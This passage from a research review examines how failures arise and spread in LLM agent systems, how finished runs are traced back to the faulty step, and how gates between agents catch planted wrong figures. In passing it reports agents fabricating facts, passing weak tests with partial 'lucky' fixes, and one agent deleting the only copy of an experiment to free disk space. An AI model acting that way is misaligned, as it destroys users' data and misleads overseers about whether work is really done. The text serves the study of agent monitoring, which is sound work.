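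In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median distance from origin to symptom was 0.67 of the run. The median in steps was only 5.5, though the longest was 126. Most of the runs come from a system whose median run is about nine steps long. Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the step at which the wrong output is delivered as final, or at which the run ends, so the distance is bound to be long whenever the origin is early, even if the error is visible throughout. The figure therefore can't be compared with the delay of around ten steps in the terminal runs, where the symptom is the first visible sign of the error.

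In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error began. Agents acted on it in only 7 of the 68 runs. In another 60 (88%), the evidence was either in an agent's input but never mentioned by any agent (41 runs) or acknowledged by an agent that then carried on (19 runs).

Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, so they repeated the same loop in a different form.

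These figures come only from failed runs, however, so the 88% is not an estimate of how often agents in general ignore contrary evidence. An agent that notices such evidence and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, which keeps the run out of the sample. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This contrast probably overstates the difference, because they counted only responses made while recovery was still possible. A failed run often has only a dozen steps before lock-in, whereas a response at any step of a successful run counts.

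Hindsight affects the 72% as well. An annotator who knows an answer is wrong can search the trace for a contradiction, and a longer trace gives more chances to find one. The share with contrary evidence was 90% in the long, hand-crafted runs and 64% in the short ones. A live monitor would also encounter passages that seem to contradict correct beliefs, and Wang and colleagues did not examine successful runs to see how common these are.

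No human checked Claude's reading of the evidence, but Who&When's human labels for the decisive error provide a partial check on the origins. Claude's origin fell within one step of the human label in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones. In a nine-step run, two random choices would fall within one step of each other 31% of the time. Some difference is expected because an origin can come before the decisive error. Claude's origin came before the human label in 37 of the 88 runs, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan or the list of facts and the step the human marked acted on it. It came after the label in only 11 runs. This pattern makes the origins plausible, but the exact step in a long run remains uncertain.

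### One symptom, many origins

The origins of the 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" were not only varied but also divided in much the same proportions as those in the whole sample:

| Kind of origin | All 95 failed runs | The 44 runs with "incorrect verification" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | 36% |
| Fabrication | 26% | 36% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 11% | 9% |
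| Corrupted handoff | 8% | 14% |
| Faulty interface | 7% | 0% |
| Defective brief | 4% | 5% |
| Environment | 1% | 0% |

An investigator who guessed "wrong decision" before learning the symptom would be right 42% of the time. After learning it, the two best guesses would be "wrong decision" and "fabrication", each right 36% of the time.

The label means that the checker approved a wrong output, but the output could have gone wrong for many reasons before it reached the checker. If an agent made a bad decision, a checker that reasoned from the same inputs could easily repeat it. If a manager garbled the question, the answer might be correct for the question the checker saw. The outdated leave policy would get the same label, even though that error began in the retriever.

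An error's origin doesn't reliably predict its symptom either. Planning errors were among the three most common origins for each of the ten symptoms that Wang and colleagues tabulate. Some of this overlap may come from the annotation, since one model assigned both the symptoms and the origins, and the researchers expect a human check to change some of the categories. But the verification example doesn't depend on exact percentages, because a checker at the end of a pipeline can approve output that contains an error from any earlier step.

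### Errors that agents repair

All these figures come from failed runs. Agents also repaired errors in 71% of the successful terminal runs, so an early alarm is hard to interpret.

In Zhao and colleagues' runs, a monitor that caught every error would flag about 430 successes and all 1,184 failures, so 73% of flagged runs would be failures. The share is that high because the agents passed only 34% of their runs. If an agent passed 90% of its runs and 71% of its successes still contained an error, only about one in seven flagged runs would be a failure. A better agent may make fewer errors, which would raise that share, but the problem grows as agents become more reliable.

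Waiting to see whether the agent repairs the error also has drawbacks. Successful repairs in the terminal runs took a median of 5 steps. A monitor that waited 5 steps would let about half of them finish, but by then at least 56% of the failing runs would have locked in. Waiting would also waste computation, because agents rarely stop on their own. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In another 24%, the agent detected a problem but kept trying to fix the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in.

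An agent's chance of recovering from an error depends heavily on its environment. Rahman and colleagues found that bug-fixing agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed those mistakes. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues call this contrast provisional because the samples are small. Their overall recovery rate of 30.5% is close to the 27% implied by Zhao and colleagues' counts, but this is only weak confirmation because both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer.

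Newer models seem to recover from errors more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. Two language models drafted the error labels, and three researchers checked them. Agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, in a median of two and three steps respectively. On the same desktop tasks, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, and one built on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. These repair rates contradict the claim in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that accuracy never recovers after an error, at least as a general rule. The terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues also come from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so today's agents may well repair some of the errors that ended those runs.

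Many of the repaired errors were small, though. In one web task, an agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field, typed "SEA", noticed the problem a step later and reopened the airline's site. Repairing only some of a run's errors also did little to help agents finish the task. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of runs in which they repaired every error, 18.0% in which they repaired some and 20.6% in which they repaired none.

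An agent can also succeed after an error without recovering well. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how agents arrived at correct patches and classed 0.5% to 23.2% of successful coding runs, depending on the model, as "lucky passes". In most of these, the agent either made incoherent attempts until something worked or wrote a partial fix that passed because the visible tests were too weak. With a partial fix, the error stays hidden even after the run has counted as a success.

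Nearly all of this evidence also comes from sandboxes, where mistakes have few consequences. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system. But even in a sandbox, a successful run can do irreversible damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then solved its task. Researchers studying recovery would count that run as a success and an alarm just before the deletion as a false alarm.

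## Tracing a failure back from the finished run

*Failure attribution* uses the trace of a finished run to find the step that caused its failure. The output is the step number and, if several agents took part, the agent that took that step. For the website run, the correct answer would be step 2, but step 23 could easily be mistaken for it.

Researchers report two scores. *Step accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step that human annotators labelled, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier, because a run has fewer agents than steps and a method can pick the wrong step but still get the right agent.

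### Three ways to question a judge

Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, was the first large test of whether language models can trace a failure back from the finished run. In 126 of the runs, software had assembled a team of agents for each question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer and a programmer, and have up to 130 steps.

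Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and showed it the traces in three ways:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The log grows by one step at a time, and after each step the judge decides whether that step was a mistake. The search ends at the first "yes".
- **Binary search.** The judge reads the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then reads only that half, divides it again, and continues until one step is left.

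Step-by-step judging is close to what a live monitor does, but it becomes less reliable as the run gets longer. Suppose the judge wrongly objects to one correct step in ten and recognises the real mistake 80% of the time. If the mistake is at step 4, the judge has a 0.9³ × 0.8, or 58%, chance of reaching and identifying it. If the mistake is at step 20, the chance is 0.9¹⁹ × 0.8, or 11%. Binary search needs fewer decisions, but it can't recover from a wrong one. If each decision is right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 51% of eight-step runs and 33% of 32-step runs.

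In 2025, the best score for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, from a judge that read the whole log, but that method found only 8.7% of the faulty steps. The best score for finding steps was 14.2%, when the judge went through the log step by step. These figures are averages over four conditions, because Zhang and colleagues tested short and long runs, each with and without the correct answer to the original question in the prompt. On short runs, the step-by-step judge found 25.5% of the faulty steps with the correct answer and 15.3% without it. People who investigate a real failure often don't have the correct answer, so the lower figure is more realistic.

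Zhang and colleagues report that random guessing is 19.1% accurate on short runs, which would make an accuracy of 15.3% worse than chance. That baseline looks too high, because the short runs average about nine steps and a uniform guess should be right about 11% of the time. On the long runs, the step-by-step judge found four or five mistakes, while guessing would have found two or three.

Accepting near misses makes the scores look better than they are. On the long runs, the judge came within five steps of the label in 43% of cases when it read the whole log and in 34% when it went through the log step by step. But in a run of 29 steps, the average length for this group, two random choices fall within five steps of each other 34% of the time.

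### What newer models find

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on part of Who&When. The GPT-4o ranges below cover prompts with and without the correct answer.

| Judge | Steps found, short runs | Steps found, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 12.5–13.5% | 3.5–5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
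| GPT-4o, binary search | 16.6–24.0% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be noise, but the ranking among the new models may well be noise. All the scores are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which implies test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs. If so, the best recent model was correct on 11 of the long runs and the worst on 7. Who&When's labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

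Failures are harder to trace in longer and more technical runs. *Traverse*, the benchmark Rahman and colleagues built from their labelled traces, contains 1,423 runs, 885 of which failed. Six models read them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best exact score was 63.2% on bioinformatics runs, which average only about ten steps, but 32.3% on terminal runs and 26.8% on bug-fixing runs.

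Traverse also sets a harder task than Who&When, because the judge doesn't know whether the run failed and may answer that it contains no mistake. This explains why Claude Opus 4.6 found only 7.2% of first mistakes in bug-fixing runs. It reported a mistake in only 31.7% of the failed runs, and when it did, it chose the right step about 23% of the time (7.2 divided by 31.7). The same calculation gives 27% for GPT-5.5, which reported mistakes in 82% of the failed runs. Most of the difference between the two models therefore comes from how often they report a mistake at all, and an investigator who already knows the run failed would see a much smaller difference.

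### Why the answers tend to come too late

A failed run usually contains many wrong steps, and the later ones are often more conspicuous. In the traces of Rahman and colleagues, a step that followed a wrong step was itself wrong 40% of the time in bug fixing and 58% in terminal work, roughly eleven to fourteen times the rate after a correct step. First mistakes were more often errors of reasoning and planning (46%, compared with 35% of all mistakes) and less often faulty actions, such as invalid commands (24%, compared with 45%). A judge that looks for visible errors will find plenty of rejected commands, but the false belief that produced them may be a single plausible sentence near the start.

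*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) measured this bias on failed coding runs with an average of 52 steps. Of the method's wrong answers, 81% came after the step labelled as the mistake, by 14.5 steps on average. These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because when a mistake happens early, most of the possible wrong answers come after it. If the mistake is a quarter of the way through a 52-step run, a random wrong guess would come after it 76% of the time, by 20 steps on average.

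Accuracy at different positions is better evidence, since a random guess would do equally well everywhere. The method found 19% to 26% of mistakes in the first fifth of the run, depending on the model, and 54% to 57% of those in the middle. Wang, Xie and Huo suggest that a mistake in the middle stands out against the correct steps before it, whereas a run that starts from a wrong plan has no earlier correct steps for comparison. In many of the missed cases, the agent had misunderstood the problem before it changed any code, and the method chose the later step where the misunderstanding first showed in the code.

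TrajAudit is designed to handle long traces by limiting what the judge reads first. A language model predicts from the failing test and its error message which phase of the work went wrong. A filter then hides the output of most steps, keeping only code changes and text with words such as "error" or "traceback". The judge is an agent that receives the prediction and the shortened trace, and it can open any hidden output. On average, the filter hid the output of 95% of the steps, and the agent opened about a fifth of the hidden outputs.

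With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found 52.0% of the labelled steps, while the same model found 24.5% by reading the whole log at once. Accuracy fell to 34.3% without the initial guess and to 38.2% without the filter. So starting from the symptom helps overall, but it could contribute to the late answers. In the website run, the filter would keep git's message at step 23 and hide the empty output of step 2. Wang, Xie and Huo do not report whether late answers became rarer when they removed either component.

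The 52% probably overstates what the method would achieve on ordinary failures. The researchers began with 500 runs and kept 102, mainly by excluding unclear tasks and every run with more than one failing test, since those failures can have several causes. Their labels have better support than most, though. For 30 runs, annotators replaced the labelled step with a correct one and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. The researchers do not report how often it would have succeeded without the correction.

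### Giving the judge more to work with

Some mistakes can't be traced to their source because the log leaves out what the agent saw. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs, such as the instructions they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents reliable attribution for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. For instance, if an agent searches for the wrong film, the log may not show whether it misread its instructions or followed bad ones.

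Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool logs and system descriptions. An agent that could search these records found 30.3% of the labelled faulty steps when it also had the correct answer to the task. Without the inputs and descriptions, it found 17%. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally much less, from 66% to 54%, presumably because an agent's role can often be guessed from its output. Recording every input is therefore one of the easiest improvements for a team that runs its own pipeline.

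Complete logs also reversed the 2025 ranking of the two methods. Reading the whole log at once found 28.1% of the faulty steps, while going step by step found 16.7%. The step-by-step method did worst on coding runs, where it found 6.8%. That would be expected if false alarms end most searches before the judge reaches the mistake.

Rerunning the system should provide stronger evidence than reading the record of its run. Chen and colleagues let their agent restart runs at suspicious steps, change something, and see what happened. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220. The method tests only steps that the agent has picked out by reading, so it can reject a bad candidate but is unlikely to find a mistake that the agent overlooked.

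Another approach is to compare several runs of the same task. FAMAS, one of the methods that Wang, Xie and Huo tested against TrajAudit, groups similar actions across the runs and looks for those that occur mainly in failed runs. It found 30.4% of the labelled steps. Comparing runs should in principle reveal a repeated early assumption even if it never causes an error message, but only if some runs avoid it. FAMAS also ignores the agents' stated reasoning, and each additional run of a coding agent costs nearly a dollar.

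### Training a judge on labelled steps

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, *Scout*, to mark every step of a trace as correct or incorrect. The first step it marks as incorrect is its answer. Scout has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the large competing models. To train it to explain its verdicts, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels and asked for the reasoning behind them. They discarded any explanation whose verdicts did not match the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate the remaining explanations on 1,904 traces. They then had it write its own and rewarded it according to how well its verdicts matched the labels.

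A simple reward would have taught it the wrong habit. Take a run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones. A judge that marks everything as correct is right about all of the correct steps and none of the incorrect ones, and the average of those two rates is 0.5. To remove this easy half mark, Rahman and colleagues multiply the rates instead. For a failed run, the reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

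where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout marks as correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it marks as incorrect. Marking everything as correct now earns nothing. A judge that accepts 24 of the 27 correct steps and catches 2 of the 3 incorrect ones earns 0.7 × 0.89 × 0.67 + 0.3, or about 0.71.

This reward gives no extra weight to the first mistake. If a run has five incorrect steps and Scout misses the first but catches the other four, R_i is still 0.8, even though its answer is too late. The training therefore discourages a judge from ignoring mistakes but does not directly discourage the bias towards symptoms.

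Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than much larger models, including in bioinformatics, which was absent from its training data. However, the step labeled as the first mistake may not be the cause of the failure, as the restarts by Shen and colleagues showed. Rahman and colleagues also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash's 77.4%, a difference of three tasks in 500.

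These gains are useful, but they don't measure attribution. Scout chooses an attempt by estimating the probability that the whole run is correct, and it can do that well without identifying where the bad runs went wrong.

### Runs that the harness ended

All these scores rest on the assumption that an agent's mistake caused each run to fail. That assumption is doubtful for many of the long runs in Who&When. The content-filter crash that Wang and colleagues found occurred in 26 of the 58 long, hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the 126 short ones. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness supplied the final answer.

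Who&When has no label for a crash. It names the orchestrator as the cause of failure in 4 of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. A method that identified the crash as the cause would therefore be marked wrong on all 25 runs, while one that had learned to pick the web surfer would often be marked right.

However, the labels aren't necessarily wrong. An agent may have wasted so many steps on a bad search that the run was still going when the filter triggered, and correcting the search could have let the team finish before then. When Wang and colleagues annotated some of these runs themselves, they recorded an earlier error as the main origin. In eight of the runs they sampled, they listed a harness fault as a second, independent cause. Such a run might still have crashed even if the agent's mistake had been corrected, so the labelled step may fail the what-if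 test that defines a decisive error.

Nobody has published scores without the crashed runs, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it could be large. If the 28 long runs in the test by Zheng and colleagues are typical, about 12 of them crashed. Anywhere from none to all of Claude Opus 4.8's 11 correct answers could then come from the other 16 runs, so its accuracy on those runs could be anywhere from 0% to 69%. A text search is enough to find the crashes, so future comparisons could easily report scores for crashed runs separately from the rest.

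### Reading the judge's activations

Zheng and colleagues suspected that models detect more mistakes than they report. As a language model processes text, it represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which each layer updates. A *linear probe* is a simple formula for recovering a fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contained the fact in an accessible form, whether or not the model would have reported it.

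They tested seven small open models, with half a billion to seven billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads a whole trace once, without answering any question.
2. For each step of the trace, the researchers save the activations at the step's last token. They do this at two places in every layer.
3. At each of these places, they train a probe on traces with known answers. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, s = w·x̂ + b, where x̂ is the list of activations after rescaling. Training adjusts w and b so that labelled mistakes get high scores and other steps get low ones. Because each trace has only one labelled mistake, errors on that step count for more.
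4. On a new trace, the probe scores every step, and the highest score is its answer.

On short runs, step-by-step prompting of Qwen 7B found the labelled step in 8 of 63 runs (12.7%), while a probe on the model's activations found it in 30 (47.6%).

Zheng and colleagues then tried to get the models to output what the probes had detected, using a method called *grafting*. It works on *attention heads*, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. A head distributes its attention over all the earlier tokens, so the researchers can add up how much goes to each step of a trace. They first select up to five *locator heads*, whose attention falls mostly on the labelled mistake in the training traces, and then up to five *writer heads*, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives as its answer.

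On a new trace, each locator head votes for the step to which it pays most attention. The winning step number corresponds to a direction in the model's activations that makes this number a more likely answer. Grafting pushes the output of each writer head in that direction:

z_i ← z_i + β (‖z‖ / ‖v_i‖) v_i

Here z_i is the output of writer head i, v_i is the direction translated into that head's terms, and ‖z‖ is the size of the combined output of all heads in the layer. The constant β sets the strength of the push.

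The results for the three Qwen models show how the methods compare. The prompting column gives the best of three prompting methods.

| Model | Runs | Prompting | Grafting | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | Short | 23.8% | 38.1% | 36.5% |
| | Long | 10.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Short | 20.6% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| | Long | 17.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Short | 14.3% | 30.2% | 47.6% |
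| | Long | 7.1% | 10.7% | 28.6% |

### Do the models know more than they say?

Zheng and colleagues call the difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". On short runs, it is too large to be due to chance, even with only 63 traces. But the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the prompts contained none. People who label failures have habits, such as marking the step that acts on a wrong plan rather than the earlier step that produced it. A probe can learn those habits from the labels, but a prompted model has to guess them. A fairer test would put labelled examples in the prompt or use the same traces to train the model to answer.

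A more serious problem is that the probe may rely on position. Activations usually carry information about where a token is in a text and which agent is speaking. If a third of the labelled mistakes fell on the same step number, a probe that detected only that number would be right a third of the time without recognising any mistakes. The necessary control is to train the same kind of probe on only the step number, the length of the run and the agent's name. Zheng and colleagues report no such baseline, so nobody can tell how much of the 47.6% comes from recognising mistakes.

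The effect of model size gives some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. In all three model families, the probes did better on the larger models. Position alone would not predict this, since small models have access to it too, although larger models also give the probe more numbers to work with. In the Qwen family, however, grafting worked best on the smallest model. If grafting released real knowledge of what went wrong, we would expect the most capable model to benefit most.

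Grafting is also difficult to use as evidence because a strong enough push makes the model output whichever number the locator heads voted for. The score then measures how accurate the vote was, and the researchers chose those heads by checking them against labels. A head that usually attends to early steps could have been chosen for that reason alone. One could count the votes without altering the model, and if the accuracy were the same, the graft would have added nothing.

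The small samples matter more when the differences are small. On long runs, Qwen 7B's improvement from 7.1% to 10.7% with grafting is a difference of one run. Zheng and colleagues trained probes at 56 places in Qwen 7B and do not say how they chose the one they report. With 63 test traces, a score near 40% has a standard error of about six points, so choosing the place with the best test score could raise the reported result by several points through luck.

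Even if the gap is real in small models, it may not limit large ones. When simply asked, recent models found 43% to 52% of the faulty steps on short runs and 25% to 39% on long ones, about as many as the best probe found in the small models. Researchers would need access to the large models' activations to check whether they have the same gap, and companies rarely give outsiders that access.

The probes could also be used while a run is in progress. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at step 5 depend only on the text up to step 5, and a probe would give that step the same score if the run had stopped there. Choosing the highest score requires the complete trace, but a monitor could compare each new score with a fixed threshold.

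## Checking each output before the next step uses it

A *gate* is a check that runs after one step produces an output and before the next step uses it, so it can stop an error from spreading. It checks only one output at a time, whereas an investigator tracing back a failed run can look at several together.

### How a gate works

A check between steps needs the output, something to compare it with, and a rule for what to do when they don't match. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, the verifier receives the agent's input and output, along with a written requirement for the subtask. It is instructed to confirm facts with tools instead of trusting the agent's explanation.

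*From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate gate for agents that adapt published methods to a company's recommendation system. Two checkers examine each important output without seeing the private reasoning of the agent that produced it. One receives the step's input, the output and the available evidence, such as the source paper or a log, and lists specific objections. The other lists the information the next step will need, without seeing the output, and the harness then looks for anything on that list that the output lacks. This catches omissions, which are easy to overlook when reading a finished text. The agent revises its output and both checkers look again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If problems remain, the harness stops that line of work, returns to an earlier valid state or asks for help.

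A gate can block a faulty output, correct it, or annotate it and let the next agent decide what to do. *VReAct* (2026) counts a check as verification only if a separate component makes it and the harness enforces the verdict, so annotation alone doesn't qualify. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines annotation with enforcement. It checks intermediate claims in the background and returns any refutation with the agent's next call. The agent may already have acted on the claim by then. On some tasks, it also sends the agent back to work up to three times if it tries to finish with an unverified final claim.

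### Form, source and content

Checks of *form* test whether an output is complete and correctly structured. *PhenoIntel* (2026), a web application that analyses plant images, has such a check at every stage boundary. One confirms that the request includes an image, and another that the chosen model suits the type of image. Each takes less than 50 milliseconds and uses no AI model. Such checks can't detect a well-formed value that is false.

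Checks of *source* trace each claim to its source and test whether the source supports it. In *Demystifying deep search* (2025), an agent must split its answer into single claims and attach the ID of a stored piece of evidence to each. The verifier opens the evidence and checks that it supports the claim. The agent needs to record the source when it first stores the claim. Otherwise, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, a later check can examine only the claim's surface content.

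Wang and colleagues used a model to annotate 95 failed runs. It labeled a rule against storing unsourced claims as the most direct remedy in 20 of them, more than any other control. Most of these 20 failures were fabrications. Nobody reran the agents with the rule in place, so its effect is untested. An agent that invents a fact can also invent a citation, so the check has to open the cited source.

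*Content* checks compare the output with a reference, such as a trusted figure, a test or the actual state of a machine. The answer based on the outdated leave policy would pass a source check but fail a comparison with the current policy.

In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, the gate improved the form of the agents' code much more than its content. The code's completeness rose from 92% to 97% and its observability from 67% to 100%, but its agreement with the original proposal rose only from 50% to 52%. The same model wrote and checked the code, and the researchers warn that it may miss the same errors in both roles even when the contexts are separate.

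### How a wrong figure becomes an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested gates in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes growth rates and ratios, a writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. Each agent after the first receives only the previous agent's text. They used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about real filings, and planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output, two or three per question. They changed amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

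They illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion:

| Agent | What happens to the false figure |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Its output gives the cost as $71.2 billion |
| Analyst | It calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year |
| Writer | It describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions |
| Reviewer | It approves the analysis as well structured, with sound reasoning |

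The growth rate is harder to check than the original figure because it depends on two years. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If the $65.7 billion was correct, the true cost had fallen by 4%, so the writer had no headwinds to explain. The reviewer could not have detected this because it had no filings and the text was internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar checked each agent's output in two ways to measure how detectable the errors remained. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and a *numeric matcher* (ordinary software) compared figures with reference values.

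| Output of | Judge | Matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewriting destroys information needed to verify the original claim. That can happen, but the fall in the judge's detection rate from 72.0% to 50.9% doesn't show that the remaining errors became harder to detect. The percentages are out of all 346 figures at every stage, so a wrong figure that the writer left out counts as undetected. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final report. If the same share remained here, the judge caught about 84% of them (50.9 divided by 60.7), which is more than the 72.0% it caught at the start. This estimate is crude, because a false growth rate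 can remain after the figure behind it has gone.

The Boeing example also fits the explanation poorly, because the writer's sentence still contains "$71.2B", which anyone with the filing could check. The judge had no filing at any stage and had to rely on plausibility. Four other models that examined the researcher's output, also without the filing, found between 51% and 87% of the errors. They did well on percentages but missed more of the errors in dollar amounts, since a large company's costs can be 20% too high and still look reasonable. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for the judge, which matters because a judge that flagged every figure would catch 100% of the errors.

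### What the gates changed

In the main experiment, all four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions: no check, a check after the last agent, and gates at all three handoffs. The end check and the gates used the same matcher. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a note for the next agent with the correction and an instruction to use it.

| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
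| Wrong figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with none of the wrong figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The effect of the gates is much too large to be chance. Of the 346 wrong figures, 163 survived without checks but not with gates, and only 9 did the reverse. (The appendix swaps the labels on these two numbers, but the totals show which is which.)

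The quality score was 3.93 with gates and 4.44 with the end check. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower score to lost corrections. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate intervened, the next agent dropped the false figure without using the correct one, which left a gap in the report. False alarms were rare, with only one of the 266 interventions rejecting a correct value. The score also measures internal consistency without access to the facts, so a fluent report based on a false cost figure can score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

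This explanation is plausible, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The end check could not change a report, so the pipeline with an end check should have produced reports as good as those from the pipeline with no check. Their scores differ by 0.28, which must be due to chance or inconsistent scoring. The gates lowered the score by less than that, 0.23, compared with no check.

### Timing or the power to correct?

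Singh and Pawar's experiment varied both where a check was placed and what it could do, although they describe placement as the only variable and conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The gates could pass on corrections, while the end check could only detect errors. The survival rate with the end check therefore had to match the rate with no check, apart from chance, and the 2.3-point difference between them amounts to eight figures. A gate that could only detect errors would have done just as badly at the first handoff.

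An end check that could correct errors might do almost as well as gates. The matcher in the first experiment found 67.1% of the errors in the final output. If an end check removed that share of the 58.4% still present, about 19% would survive, compared with 16.2% with gates. This is only a rough estimate because the two experiments used different models. It also leaves out the rework that a correction at the first handoff avoids, which is the best argument for early gates. Replacing $71.2 billion in the final report would not remove the false growth rate or the invented headwinds, so the analyst and the writer would have to redo their work.

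The matcher also had the advantage of reference values, which few real pipelines would have. In the first experiment, these included the researcher's output from before Singh and Pawar altered it. A company would have to extract reliable figures from the filings, which is the researcher agent's job. A company that already had those figures could give them directly to the analyst.

Finally, every error was in the researcher's output, just before the first gate. Real errors can also begin later, for example when the analyst divides the wrong numbers or the writer invents a cause, and the first gate would not catch them.

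Even in this experiment, the first gate may have contributed less than it seems. It caught 75.4% of the errors, and the later gates found only five more, bringing the total to 76.9%. But the analyst often kept a figure despite the warning, and 70.2% of the wrong figures remained in its output, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. The larger drop came after the second gate, when 24.6% remained in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. The second warning may therefore have caused much of the reduction. Singh and Pawar did not test the first gate alone, which weakens their advice about where to spend a limited budget.

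### Why the survival formula fails

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for the share of errors that survive in a pipeline with gates. If s_k is the share of errors that escape gate k, then

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of the errors would survive, but 16.2% did. The paper attributes the gap to the gates missing figures whose format had changed, but the measured escape rates already include those misses.

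The product actually estimates the share of errors that escape all three gates. Since at least one gate caught 76.9%, that share was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. Multiplying the rates works only if the misses are independent, meaning that an error missed by one gate is no more likely than any other to escape the next. In general,

P(escape all) = P(miss 1) × P(miss 2, given miss 1) × P(miss 3, given both)

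The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only five of these. An error that the first gate missed therefore had a 94% chance of getting past the other two, while the formula gives 43% (0.483 × 0.893). All three gates used the same matcher, so a figure written in a form that the matcher can't interpret will probably get past every gate.

Yet the share of errors that survived (16.2%) was lower than the share that escaped (23.1%). An error can disappear without any gate catching it if the analyst or the writer leaves the figure out. This happened to 39.3% of the errors in the pipeline with no check, where the formula would predict that all of them survive. A better formula has to separate escape from survival:

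P(survival) = 0.231 × r + 0.769 × c

where r is the share of escaped errors that stay in the report and c is the share of caught errors that do. If escaped errors remain as often as in the pipeline with no check (r = 0.607), they account for 14.0 of the 16.2 points. The rest requires only about 3% of the caught errors to remain. Singh and Pawar don't publish the actual split, but these values show that the two measured rates are compatible.

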